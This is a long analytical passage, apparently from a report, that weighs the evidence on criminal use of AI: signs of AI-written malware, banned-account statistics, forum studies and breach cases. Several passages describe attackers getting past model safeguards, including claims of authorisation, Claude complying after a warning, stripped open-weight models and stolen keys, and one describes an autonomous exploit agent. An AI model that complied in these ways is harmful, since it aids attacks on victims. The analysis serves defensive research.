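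| Long explanations and help text | An exploit that Google reported in May 2026 | Tutorials and careful programmers use the same style |
| Invented facts | The same exploit gave its flaw a severity score that was made up | People can make up scores too |
| Comments that reveal a disguise | CANFAIL, used against Ukraine, labelled its decoy code as unused | A programmer may have left notes for a colleague |
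| Large amounts of pointless code | LONGSTREAM, also used against Ukraine, checked for daylight saving time 32 times | Ordinary software can generate filler too |

Traces of a coding service are the best evidence in this table because they point to a particular tool. COINBAIT, which Google identified in November 2025, imitated a major cryptocurrency exchange to steal logins. Google found that it used software components from the coding service Lovable and loaded images from Lovable's servers. Google also cited the site's complexity and wordy status messages, but these are weaker signs because experienced web developers also build complex sites and write long messages.

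The motive in this case was money. Google had high confidence that some of the activity overlapped with UNC5356, a group that deceives customers of banks and cryptocurrency companies by text message and phone. It thought that several criminal groups might be using the kit. Google was more cautious about the role of AI, saying only that AI tools had "likely accelerated" the kit's construction. It didn't report how many people had lost money.

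The comments in CANFAIL are also fairly persuasive evidence that a model wrote some of its code. Its developers had filled the program with harmless code to hide the harmful part, but comments identified the blocks that did nothing. Google inferred that the developers had asked a model for filler and that the model had added the comments. A person trying to fool analysts would have little reason to write them. CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM appeared in attacks that Google linked to Russia, so they are evidence about how to detect AI-written malware rather than about crime for profit.

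In March 2026, Microsoft cited weaker signs of AI authorship in malware from the North Korean group Coral Sleet, namely emoji markers and chatty comments. A criminal could even add such comments by hand to seem less skilled, and analysts would wrongly attribute the code to a model.

The opposite mistake, overlooking AI use, is probably more common. A developer can delete the comments or ask the model to leave them out, which leaves analysts with much less evidence. Analysts are therefore more likely to catch careless users of AI than careful ones, and finding few signs of AI in a collection of malware doesn't show that few of the developers used it.

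Even a correct judgement reveals little about uplift, because the code can contain the same comments whether a model designed the whole program or only tidied up code that the developer had already finished. Logs are better evidence because they can show what the developer had before asking for help.

### The zero-day exploit of May 2026

A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about and so has had zero days to fix. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Criminals value zero-day exploits because victims can't protect themselves by installing an update.

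In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. Prominent cybercriminals had planned to use it against many targets at once. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool, which Google did not name, for managing computer systems through a web browser. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a service accepts a password, but the attackers would still have needed a valid username and password.

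Google said that finding the exploit first "may have prevented" its use. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that errors in the criminals' implementation had probably interfered with its use too, and that users of the vulnerable tool could now install a patch. The Next Web overstated Google's claim by reporting that Google had prevented the attack. It also concluded that criminals were using AI to find flaws "at scale", although Google had described only one such flaw. It quoted Google as saying that the group had "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation". The criminals probably wanted money, but Google didn't say how they planned to make it.

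Google had high confidence that a model helped the criminals both to discover the flaw and to turn it into an exploit. The evidence is stronger for the exploit, because the script contained textbook-style explanations, detailed help menus and the made-up severity score. Security organisations publish such scores for known flaws, so nobody could have looked one up for a flaw that was still secret. A criminal has little reason to invent a score for a private script, but language models often add plausible details that nobody requested.

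Google concluded that a model had helped find the flaw mainly because of the kind of flaw it was. The tool's developer had written an exception into the code that contradicted the rule requiring a second check. Automated scanners are good at finding crashes and unsafe handling of input, but they easily miss this kind of contradiction. A language model may notice it because it can relate the exception to the developer's aim, but human experts can notice it too. One of the criminals could have found the flaw unaided and asked a model only to write the script. Google's high confidence therefore seems justified for the script but too strong for the discovery, unless Google has unpublished evidence.

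The criminals' conversations with the model could settle this, but Google did not believe that they had used Gemini. Another provider may have the logs, or nobody may have them if the criminals ran an open-weight model. In the same report, Google described a North Korean group that had sent thousands of repetitive prompts analysing known flaws and testing exploits for them. This is good evidence that the group was using AI to develop exploits, but even these logs don't show that any of the exploits worked against a victim.

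### Exploits for flaws that are already public

Most attackers don't need a zero-day because many organisations are slow to install updates. An update can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to see what the maker fixed. In September 2026 Google reported that attackers were using models to turn public information about flaws into working exploits. Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

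By November Google had found exploit_agent, the automated attack program mentioned earlier, on an exposed server. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) explains that the program compared popular web applications before and after an update, looked for the flaw the update had fixed, drafted an exploit and ran it. Google said it was the first time it had seen attackers' software find and exploit flaws without human involvement.

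The server held data stolen from victims, so its operator was carrying out real attacks. But the operator may have stolen some of that data using other tools on the server, which were for guessing passwords and keeping control of hacked websites. In the settings, exploit_agent was labelled a "pilot". Comments in Russian and an apparent interest in French media, entertainment and education websites hint at the operator's language and targets but do not establish a financial motive.

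Broader figures are also hard to interpret. Google found that disclosures of flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026, and it counted 22 zero-day exploits in August, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. AI may well have contributed, but these figures don't separate exploits made with AI from others. Honest researchers also use AI to find flaws, which increases the number they disclose.

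A count of published exploits can be even more misleading. On 21 October 2026, official patches came out for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. According to Help Net Security, hundreds of exploits that didn't work then appeared online, part of a flood of AI-generated code with false claims about what it could do. Security researchers still had to check each one.

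## Counts and samples of banned accounts

Case reports can't show how common misuse is. That requires both a count and the total it came from (the denominator). If a company bans 500 accounts for fraud one year and 1,000 the next, fraud may have doubled, or the company may have become twice as good at finding it. The figures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have published mostly don't rule out either explanation.

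### Anthropic's 832 accounts

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user had done, then matched the techniques in each summary to ATT&CK, a MITRE catalogue of attack techniques. ATT&CK groups techniques under 14 "tactics", or purposes, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. The accounts covered all 14 tactics and 482 separate techniques.

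The researchers chose the 832 accounts because Anthropic knew enough about each one to identify the techniques used, so they are not a random sample. In its summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic calls them "just a subset" of the accounts it banned but doesn't give the full number. This selection favours busy users, since someone who asked for one phishing email and never came back would probably not be in the study. The median account in the study used Claude for 16 techniques, and the median for everyone Anthropic banned for hacking is probably lower.

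The way accounts were selected for the sample also weakens one of Anthropic's conclusions. The least-skilled users in the sample averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, which Anthropic took as a sign that AI has nearly eliminated the difference between them. But if unskilled users who tried only two or three techniques left too little detail to be included, the real gap could be wider.

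The researchers recorded 13,873 actions, or about 17 per account. The median number of different techniques per account was close to that, at 16, so an "action" is probably one technique counted once per account, however often the user asked for it.

| What people used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
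| Collecting data from compromised systems | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security software | About 55% |
| Hiding malicious code inside legitimate programs | 30.3% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

These percentages describe what people sought to do, which they didn't always achieve. The American telecoms company Verizon used most of the same accounts in its yearly report on data breaches, the *2026 DBIR* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic's classification covers both users who had the model write code for a technique and users who had it carry the technique out. About 465 accounts sought to collect data from compromised systems, but some may have written a data-stealing program and never run it.

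How common a technique seems also depends on whether one counts accounts or actions. Moving through a victim's network appears in 6.5% of accounts but makes up 0.7% of the recorded actions. One person can hold several accounts. The ScopeCreep developer in OpenAI's June 2025 report opened a new one for every conversation. Verizon describes its accounts as "unique threat actors", but if Anthropic failed to connect accounts like these, one criminal could count several times.

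Guru and colleagues do not break down the accounts by motive, so financial crime cannot be separated from other hacking. Someone who wants malware may be a thief, a spy or an activist, and the researchers' main example of a high-risk actor is a suspected state espionage campaign. The study also leaves out fraud that involves no hacking, such as romance scams, because Anthropic drew the accounts from those it had banned under its rules on cyber misuse. The 67.3% is therefore a share of well-documented, banned hackers of every kind, not a share of criminals who use AI.

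### How the risk score works

The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | How clear the user's intent was, their technical skill, signs from threat intelligence, and efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the user's way of accessing it was |
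| Impact | 0 to 30 | Ratings from Anthropic's classifiers, and investigators' view of actual or potential consequences |

Claude grades the user's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. This is hard to judge, because a novice who pastes in code from another model could look like an expert. But the skill grades made little difference to the ranking. When the researchers removed skill from the score, the six highest accounts stayed in the same order, and the rankings of all 832 accounts with and without skill had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings. This test doesn't show that the grades were accurate, or that the rest of the score measures danger well.

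Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Anthropic adds them instead, to notice dangerous activity before there is a victim. For example, an account with 25 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact would score 55, above the sample's average of 46.8. Guru and colleagues explain that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The score is a sensible way to decide which accounts to investigate first, but a rise in the average doesn't mean that victims lost more.

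The vulnerability part of the score gives the most points for using coding agents and API access. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code. Surprisingly, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in risk between people who used only the chat window, only the API or only coding agents. Either the interface adds few points, or chat users gained enough points in other parts of the score to offset the difference. Moving through a victim's network, however, was associated with a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this averaged 56.4.

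### Did the attackers become more dangerous?

The study's main finding is a rise in the share of accounts with medium risk or higher, from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the next six. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier. They also write that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing, but they don't say how many of the 832 accounts came from each half of the year.

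The rise is mostly a move from low to medium risk. Verizon reported that fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts it received (at most seven) were in the high or critical tiers. Anthropic added 39 accounts when it extended the data by a month. If the earlier scores stayed the same, those tiers would contain at most 46 of the 832 accounts, or about 5.5%, even if all 39 added accounts were high or critical.

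The same rise could appear even if the people misusing Claude did not change. As an invented example, suppose that in each half of the year 1,110 accounts deserved a rating of medium or higher and 2,200 deserved a low one. In the first half, Anthropic finds and documents a tenth of each group, so its sample has 111 serious accounts (those rated medium or higher) and 220 others, and 33.5% of the sample is serious. In the second half, Anthropic gets better at finding serious misuse and documents 281 of the serious accounts, or about a quarter, but still only 220 of the others. Serious accounts now make up 56.1% of the sample. The two samples in this example also add up to 832 accounts.

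What matters is the ratio of serious accounts to others. In the first half it was 33.5 to 66.5, or about 0.50, and in the second it was 56.1 to 43.9, or about 1.28. Dividing 1.28 by 0.50 gives roughly 2.5. Serious accounts would therefore have to become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to the others, for detection to explain the entire rise. A smaller change would explain part of it:

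| Change in the relative chance that a serious account enters the sample | Share of serious accounts in the second half, with no change among users |
|---|---|
| None | 33.5% |
| 1.5 times | 43.0% |
| 2 times | 50.2% |
| 2.54 times | 56.1% |

Anthropic has not published its detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell which row is closest to the truth. Some improvement in detection is likely, though, because Anthropic announced in August 2025, around the end of the first six months, that it was building a classifier for attacks like GTG-2002's. Such a classifier would catch serious cases. The ratio could also change without a new classifier, for example if investigators spent more time documenting serious accounts and less on the rest.

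Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection "may have contributed" to the rise, but point out that people also increasingly used Claude for work inside networks they had already entered. Searches for user accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9% and automated removal of data by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and the development of malware and other tools by 12%. But if Anthropic became better at finding people who were already inside a network, the sample would contain more of the techniques used there even if nobody's habits had changed. The shifts are also modest, and the median number of techniques was 16 in both halves.

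Better detection might also have raised the scores directly. Verizon lists the number of "detection hits" among the signals that Anthropic used to rate risk, and classifier ratings are part of the impact score. More sensitive classifiers could therefore have led Anthropic to give the same behaviour a higher score. New models could also have raised the scores, because the vulnerability part depends on how much the model can do. In that case the danger might really have grown, but because Claude had improved rather than because its users had become more ambitious.

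Small changes like these could have a large effect if many accounts were close to the boundary between low and medium, but the researchers do not report how many were. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, an average increase of about six points would raise the share from 33.5% to 56.1%.

Attackers may still have changed, and the data could even miss part of a real increase if serious attackers learned to avoid detection. In *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) noted that the most capable attackers may use open-source models or other providers. It concluded that the data probably understate what they do, which is plausible. But the firm also treated the study as evidence of a change in "the attacker population itself", when the study only describes people whom Anthropic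 caught. Anthropic's summary more carefully calls the findings "consistent with" AI making attackers more of a threat. They are equally consistent with Anthropic having become better at catching dangerous users.

Anthropic probably has the data to check whether better detection explains the rise in the share. It could count only the later accounts that its March 2025 detection methods would also have caught, and score them with the original classifiers. If the share still rose steeply, better detection would be a much less likely explanation.

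### What Verizon added

Verizon compared the accounts with real break-ins. Its report covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, collected from police forces, insurers, security firms and others, with the motive recorded where investigators know it. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), money was a motive in 78% of breaches in education and 99% in healthcare. Readers cannot apply those percentages to Anthropic's accounts, because people who ask Claude for malware may differ from people who break into a hospital's systems.

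Verizon first examined whether AI was helping attackers do anything unusual. For each technique that people had sought help with, it counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools that already used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. This is good evidence that most of the people in the sample used Claude for well-known techniques. As Verizon acknowledges, it can't rule out new techniques, because Anthropic had sorted everything into a catalogue of existing ones.

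Verizon then looked at how attackers get in. Phishing made up 44% of the entry techniques for which people sought AI help, and exploiting software flaws made up 32%. Phishing's share of breaches stayed at 16%, although one might expect it to rise if AI had made phishing much more effective. Verizon suggested that AI might not be improving the success rate against the organisations in its data.

That conclusion is reasonable but tentative. Phishing would still account for 16% of breaches even if phishing and every other method led to twice as many. The two sets of data also overlap by only eight months, because the breaches took place between November 2024 and October 2025, while Verizon's data from Anthropic run from March 2025 to February 2026. The report also leaves out fraud against individuals, where fluent messages in a victim's own language may help most.

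Some of these figures became less accurate as they spread. The web page for Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) presents the median of 15 techniques per account as "15 different attack techniques" that AI now supports, although Anthropic had counted 482 across its sample. Verizon also found that 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw. According to the headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR*, AI helped hackers in those 31%, but Verizon's figure covers all such breaches, whether or not the attackers used AI. Mishcon de Reya cited the same 31%, up from 20% a year earlier, as wider support for Anthropic's trend. The rise is weak support because slower patching could also cause it, and Verizon found that organisations had become slower to patch critical flaws.

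### OpenAI's 40 networks

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had "disrupted and reported over 40 networks" since February 2024, or about two a month. The count includes the five state-linked groups in its first disclosure. It covers networks engaged in state surveillance, influence operations, scams and hacking, and OpenAI gives no separate total for financial crime.

A network can be almost any size. One case in the October 2025 report involves a single operator with a few accounts, and another involves a scam centre with enough workers to need help assigning dormitory places. Each presumably counts as one network. OpenAI doesn't say whether a network that returns after a ban is counted again.

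The total covers only networks that OpenAI both disrupted and reported, so it depends on what the company chooses to publish. It is also a running total, so it cannot fall. A faster rise could reflect more misuse, more investigators at OpenAI, or a decision to publish more of their cases.

Adding up different companies' totals would not help much, since the companies sometimes catch the same people and a combined total could count them twice. OpenAI noted that an influence operation Anthropic exposed in 2025 was linked to the actor behind one OpenAI had disrupted in 2024.

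### Checking for scams and running them

OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times" as often as scammers use it. The estimate compares interactions, not users or victims, according to a summary on OpenAI's forum of a talk by Jack Stubbs, one of the company's investigators. OpenAI has not published how it made the estimate.

OpenAI's ratio of scam checks to scam interactions implies a great deal of fraud. The company says that people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams "millions of times a month". If that means at least two million checks, and there are at most three checks for each scam interaction, then scammers use ChatGPT at least about 670,000 times a month. This estimate is inferred from OpenAI's two statements, because the company does not publish a figure for scam use.

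The estimate may also be too favourable, because it is much easier to recognise someone checking for a scam than someone running one. A person who pastes in a suspicious text message and asks whether it is genuine makes their purpose clear, while a scammer may only ask for a translation. OpenAI says that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into this "gray zone". If it counts only the scammers it can identify, it will undercount them and the ratio will be too high.

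Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists. A scammer can send one message to thousands of people, while checking a message with ChatGPT normally protects one person, and only if the answer is right and arrives before they pay. For each scam operation in its October 2025 report, OpenAI found that the model had helped at least one person correctly identify the scam. That finding doesn't show how often the model gave a wrong answer.

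A higher ratio in future could be good news if it meant that more people checked suspicious messages or fewer scammers used ChatGPT, but it could also mean that scammers had moved to another model or become harder to spot. The Washington Times (2025) and the summary of Stubbs's talk both gave the ratio as "three times", leaving out the "up to" that made OpenAI's figure an upper limit.

### Microsoft's $4 billion

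*Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025), Microsoft's article on "AI-powered deception", reports that the company thwarted $4 billion in fraud attempts between April 2024 and April 2025. A note at the end defines this figure as the total of all fraud and scam attempts against Microsoft and its customers, so it does not measure fraud committed with AI. One of the article's examples is a ransomware group that phoned people, posing as technical support, and Microsoft had seen no AI in those attacks. Microsoft has also used the $4 billion figure in material about its own AI-powered defences.

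Microsoft does not explain how it values a failed attempt. If a thief tries ten stolen cards to buy one $1,000 laptop, the attempts might add $10,000 to the total. The figure also excludes attempts that succeeded, so readers can't tell whether Microsoft stopped nearly all of the fraud or only a small part of it.

A rise in the total amount of blocked fraud could mean more fraud, better blocking or more customers. AI could also raise the total sharply while barely changing victims' losses. Microsoft says that criminals can now set up a fake online shop in minutes, when it used to take days or weeks. If attempts take so little time, criminals may make many more careless ones, which are easier to block.

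The same article reports that Microsoft blocks an average of 4,415 suspicious Quick Assist connections a day. Quick Assist lets one person view or control another's computer, and fake support staff often misuse it. This figure is more informative because the article also gives, unusually, the share of all connection attempts that were blocked, about 5.46%, which implies roughly 81,000 attempts a day. The figure isn't specific to AI, and some of the blocked users may have been honest. But if the share rose to 8%, growth in the use of Quick Assist could not by itself explain the increase. Either suspicious connections would have become more common or Microsoft would have become quicker to block them.

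## Evidence from independent investigators, forums and experiments

Security firms, universities and journalists have also gathered evidence of how criminals use AI. Their sources include files that attackers accidentally left open on the internet, criminal forums and people who worked in scam compounds. These investigators mostly see the same kinds of misuse as the AI companies do, but their evidence gives much less support to the idea that AI turns beginners into capable criminals.

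### Chat logs from attackers' own machines

Coding agents and chat programs often save logs of the user's prompts on the user's computer. Some attackers have exposed these logs online by mistake, and Talos, the threat intelligence group of the American networking company Cisco, has collected them. In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini (2026) and five colleagues analysed logs from programs such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Biasini calls the collection "a significant corpus" but doesn't give the number of logs or attackers, so the findings can't show how common the attackers' practices are.

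Users in the collection had AI write malicious software, help run larger criminal campaigns and look for security flaws. Looking for flaws is often legal, and many of these users seem to have been after bug bounties, so some may not have been committing crimes. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that one person used AI to build a chatbot to defraud cryptocurrency users. Others seemed to be running their work on companies' compromised AI accounts, which is independent evidence for Anthropic's report of stolen keys.

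Talos found that AI helped skilled attackers far more than beginners. Beginners could produce malicious programs that technically worked but did little, and they couldn't improve on them. Skilled users produced sophisticated code and, in some cases, automated the search for unknown flaws.

One case doesn't fit this pattern neatly. A French speaker, whom Talos judged to be a novice or intermediate programmer, used AI to turn public information about a serious software flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords. According to Axios, the system scanned 9,180 computers and took passwords or source code from 54 systems, or about one in 170. That is a lot of victims for someone with modest skills, but other people had already done the hardest part of the work by finding and describing the flaw.

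Talos doesn't report how often the models refused. Biasini says that the models usually complied once the user claimed to have permission, and that refusals had little effect. One attacker switched to a model without safeguards. In another case, the model objected only after the attacker had finished building a tool for flooding websites with traffic.

Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes a single hacker who also claimed to be doing authorised work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The models therefore objected in at most 1% of the sessions, and the hacker eventually got them to comply each time. That percentage isn't a refusal rate for harmful requests, because many of the sessions may have been about harmless tasks.

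### What criminals write on their forums

The largest academic study of the subject, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), is much less dramatic. It uses CrimeBB, a database of more than 100 million posts written over 15 years by criminals and would-be criminals. The great majority have nothing to do with AI. The researchers searched for discussions of AI from November 2022 onwards, using machine learning and reading samples by hand.

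The paper's title refers to two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person can run a whole criminal gang made of AI agents. In "Vibercrime", chatbots help more people get into crime, but it remains the same sort of business. Hughes and colleagues found little sign of the Stand-Alone Complex. They also found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier, which is the main change we would expect under Vibercrime.

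Their explanation is that most cybercrime already runs on ready-made scripts, templates and rented services, so a beginner who can copy a working script gains little by asking a chatbot for a new one. Skilled programmers did use AI, mainly instead of searching for answers or checking their code for errors themselves. Beginners also came to the forums for company and status, which they can't easily get by learning from a chatbot.

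AI had a larger effect on crimes that were already heavily automated, such as search manipulation, fake social media accounts and some romance scams. This fits OpenAI's cases, in which scammers wanted translation and office work more than technical help.

These forums don't represent all criminals. Hughes and colleagues deliberately left out organised crime groups and state hackers, and a successful criminal may see no reason to discuss a useful method in public. The paper also came out in March 2026, so it can't cover most of the events in Anthropic's September report. In July, researchers told the news site Axios that the barriers to criminal use were starting to fall. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) cites better open-weight models and criminals' growing use of AI in work they already do as reasons.

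A smaller academic study covers 2,264 messages from January to July 2025, in 163 threads on 21 forums, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* (2026). Among the threads that mentioned legal AI products, 52.5% mentioned ChatGPT, 27.9% DeepSeek and 19.7% Claude. Another 50 threads were about products made for criminals, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. Many of these products were ordinary models with a different name and an added prompt.

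Researchers in Russia checked one product sold as "hacker AI" after its source code leaked. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* reports that the service used an open-weight model from the French company Mistral to summarise public articles on security. The automatic scanning and shape-shifting viruses that the seller advertised did not exist. About 200 of the more than 4,000 registered users had paid. Anyone counting advertisements for "hacker AI" would have mistaken this service for a new criminal capability.

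Benoît Dupont, a criminologist and co-author of the 2025 study, told Help Net Security that a rising share of advertised criminal products claiming to use AI would indicate where the market was heading, although "advertising does not mean adoption".

The security company Flashpoint says it collected over 22 million posts discussing or advertising AI for crime in the first half of 2026, nearly 10,000 times as many as Dupont and his colleagues read for a period of similar length. Flashpoint also monitors closed chat channels, and its total may count the same advertisement many times. Neither number measures how many criminals use AI.

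Changes over time within one set of forums are a little more informative. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* reports that the security firm Bitsight followed 16 forums from February to August 2026. Discussion of AI grew by 45% while mentions of ransomware fell by 49%. The ratio of AI talk to ransomware talk almost tripled, mainly because ransomware talk fell. Bitsight thinks police takedowns and moves to private channels explain part of that fall, so it would be a mistake to conclude that criminals had swapped ransomware for AI.

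### Do the safeguards make a difference?

Findings from the forum research and the Talos logs seem to conflict on safeguards. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a summary of the CrimeBB study, says that safeguards on the main chatbots are significantly reducing harm, although some criminals have gotten around them. Talos found that safeguards provided little protection.

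Part of the disagreement probably arises because the teams could observe different people. A beginner who gives up after two refusals may complain on a forum but leaves hardly any log for Talos to find, while someone who gets past the refusals keeps working and leaves a long one. The Talos collection therefore over-represents people for whom the safeguards failed. Forums over-represent people whose requests were refused, because criminals whose requests go through have less to complain about.

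Bitsight's figures suggest that safeguards are still at least a nuisance to criminals. Ways of getting around them were the most popular AI subject on the 16 forums it studied, and discussion of them grew by roughly three-quarters over the period. Criminals would have little reason to discuss this so much if every model did what they asked. But the figures don't show how many criminals failed to get around the safeguards, and those tired of refusals can move to a model that no provider controls.

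### Stolen keys and open-weight models

Bitsight found a seller offering an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. The buyer supplies the keys, sets a spending limit and lists the targets. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 computers, which Bitsight couldn't verify. Dupont and his colleagues had already seen forum members selling stolen or resold AI accounts in 2025. These reports, together with the compromised accounts in the Talos logs, are good independent evidence of the trade that Anthropic described.

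Prices are harder to interpret. According to Help Net Security, one reseller charged $0.053 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process) for the open-weight model GLM, while the official price was $1.12. Anyone can run their own copy of GLM, so a low price doesn't prove that the reseller used stolen keys. But a 95% discount suggests that either somebody else was paying for the computing power or buyers weren't getting the model they had paid for, as happened to GTG-50021's customers.

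Bitsight also saw mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rise sharply, especially among skilled forum members. Russian- and Chinese-language forums ranked models by how readily they complied, and some members removed the safety training themselves.

Until recently, criminals who made this move had to accept a much weaker model. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) now finds that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones on hacking tasks by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on 70 separate tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

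AISI tested only two open-weight models, chosen as candidates for the strongest at the time, and its simulations had no defenders. Even so, a criminal who could use Claude for a break-in last winter could probably do something similar with an open-weight model by the summer.

Outsiders can see some of these models because their operators haven't secured them. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days examining publicly reachable computers that ran open-weight models. They could read the system prompts of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harm, according to Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters report. In hundreds of cases, somebody had explicitly removed the safeguards. The 7.5% doesn't measure how much criminals use open-weight models, because a careful criminal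 would not leave one exposed, and a prompt that could enable harm may never have led to any.

### Cases that outsiders found first

In February 2026 Amazon published one of the best-documented cases. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian speaker, or a very small group, who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. These firewalls guard the edge of a company's network. The attacker took advantage of weak or reused passwords, the lack of a second login check and control pages that anyone on the internet could reach, and did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves.

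Amazon's investigators came across the attacker's server during routine work. The server was publicly accessible and held AI-written attack plans, stolen device settings and the code for many custom tools. The attacker had used at least two commercial AI services, one to plan the attacks and write the tools, and the other for help when stuck inside a particular network. In one case, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked how to get further.

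The attacker took complete password databases from several organisations and went after their backups, which criminals often do before encrypting files. AWS suspected a financial motive because the attacker chose targets indiscriminately, but it didn't report any ransomware or demand for money.

The attacker's notes also recorded many failures. The plans stopped working when a victim had installed updates or closed off a service, and the attacker couldn't repair a failed exploit or think of another approach. Amazon rated the attacker's basic skill as low to medium. It thought AI had supplied the labour of a larger team, but the attacker usually moved on to an easier victim when a problem required expertise.

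Amazon doesn't name the AI companies or say whether either had noticed the attacker. It shared its findings with "relevant partners", which may have included them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the companies missed the attacker, had already closed the accounts or were still investigating.

On 25 February 2026, the Israeli company Gambit Security disclosed a theft of Mexican government data. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), an unknown person used Claude to find weaknesses in government networks, write programs to exploit them and automate the theft of tax and voter records. The activity began in December and lasted about a month.

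Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but later complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. This sequence suggests that Gambit's findings prompted the ban, though Anthropic may have noticed something earlier. Claude's warning isn't evidence that Anthropic had, because a model can object in a conversation without any employee learning of it.

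Gambit later published a fuller account. It now described a single attacker, nine agencies and hundreds of millions of records, according to TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'*. The attacker had also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* dates the attack from December 2025 to February 2026, which is longer than the one month given in the first reports.

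Mexican authorities denied the breach. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, mentions the denial but classifies the theft as real. The entry's text is marked as AI-generated and appears to rely on Gambit's report, so it adds little confirmation. The attacker's motive is unknown.

Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* describes a case from the security company Acronis in which an operator connected more than ten AI models to hacking tools and directed them through messaging apps. The targets included government systems in Taiwan and universities in Thailand. The article doesn't say what any of the AI companies had noticed, and each may have seen only fragments of the work.

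Outside investigators also have a selection problem. Amazon, Talos and CrowdStrike, which investigated the attacks on South Korean banks, all relied on files that attackers had left exposed. Leaving files exposed is a beginner's mistake, although experts sometimes make it too. Their findings therefore probably overrepresent unskilled attackers, which could make AI look like a tool mainly for the unskilled.

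### What scam workers and victims can tell

The best independent evidence on scams comes from people who worked in scam operations. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people from scam compounds in South East Asia between 2022 and 2025. Of the 145, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking victims. The others included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

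The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed after that said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to translate messages, improve the tone and draft replies from the conversation so far. OpenAI reported the same tasks from its own records, a very different source from interviews. However, the researchers found the interviewees through charities and personal contacts, so their answers don't show that every compound uses ChatGPT.

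The workers said their bosses had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. On hacking forums, by contrast, interest in GLM and DeepSeek is growing. The interviews are older than the forum evidence, however, and a gang that runs a Chinese model on its own computers doesn't have to send any data to China.

In one division of a scam company in Myanmar, 87% of the roughly 300 staff made first contact with victims or built their trust. Gressel and colleagues argue that an AI model could do most of this scripted, text-based work. Senior staff took over when it was time to get the money, and interviewees thought that stage was too important to automate. They also said gangs hadn't yet replaced the other workers because trafficked people were still cheaper than the models.

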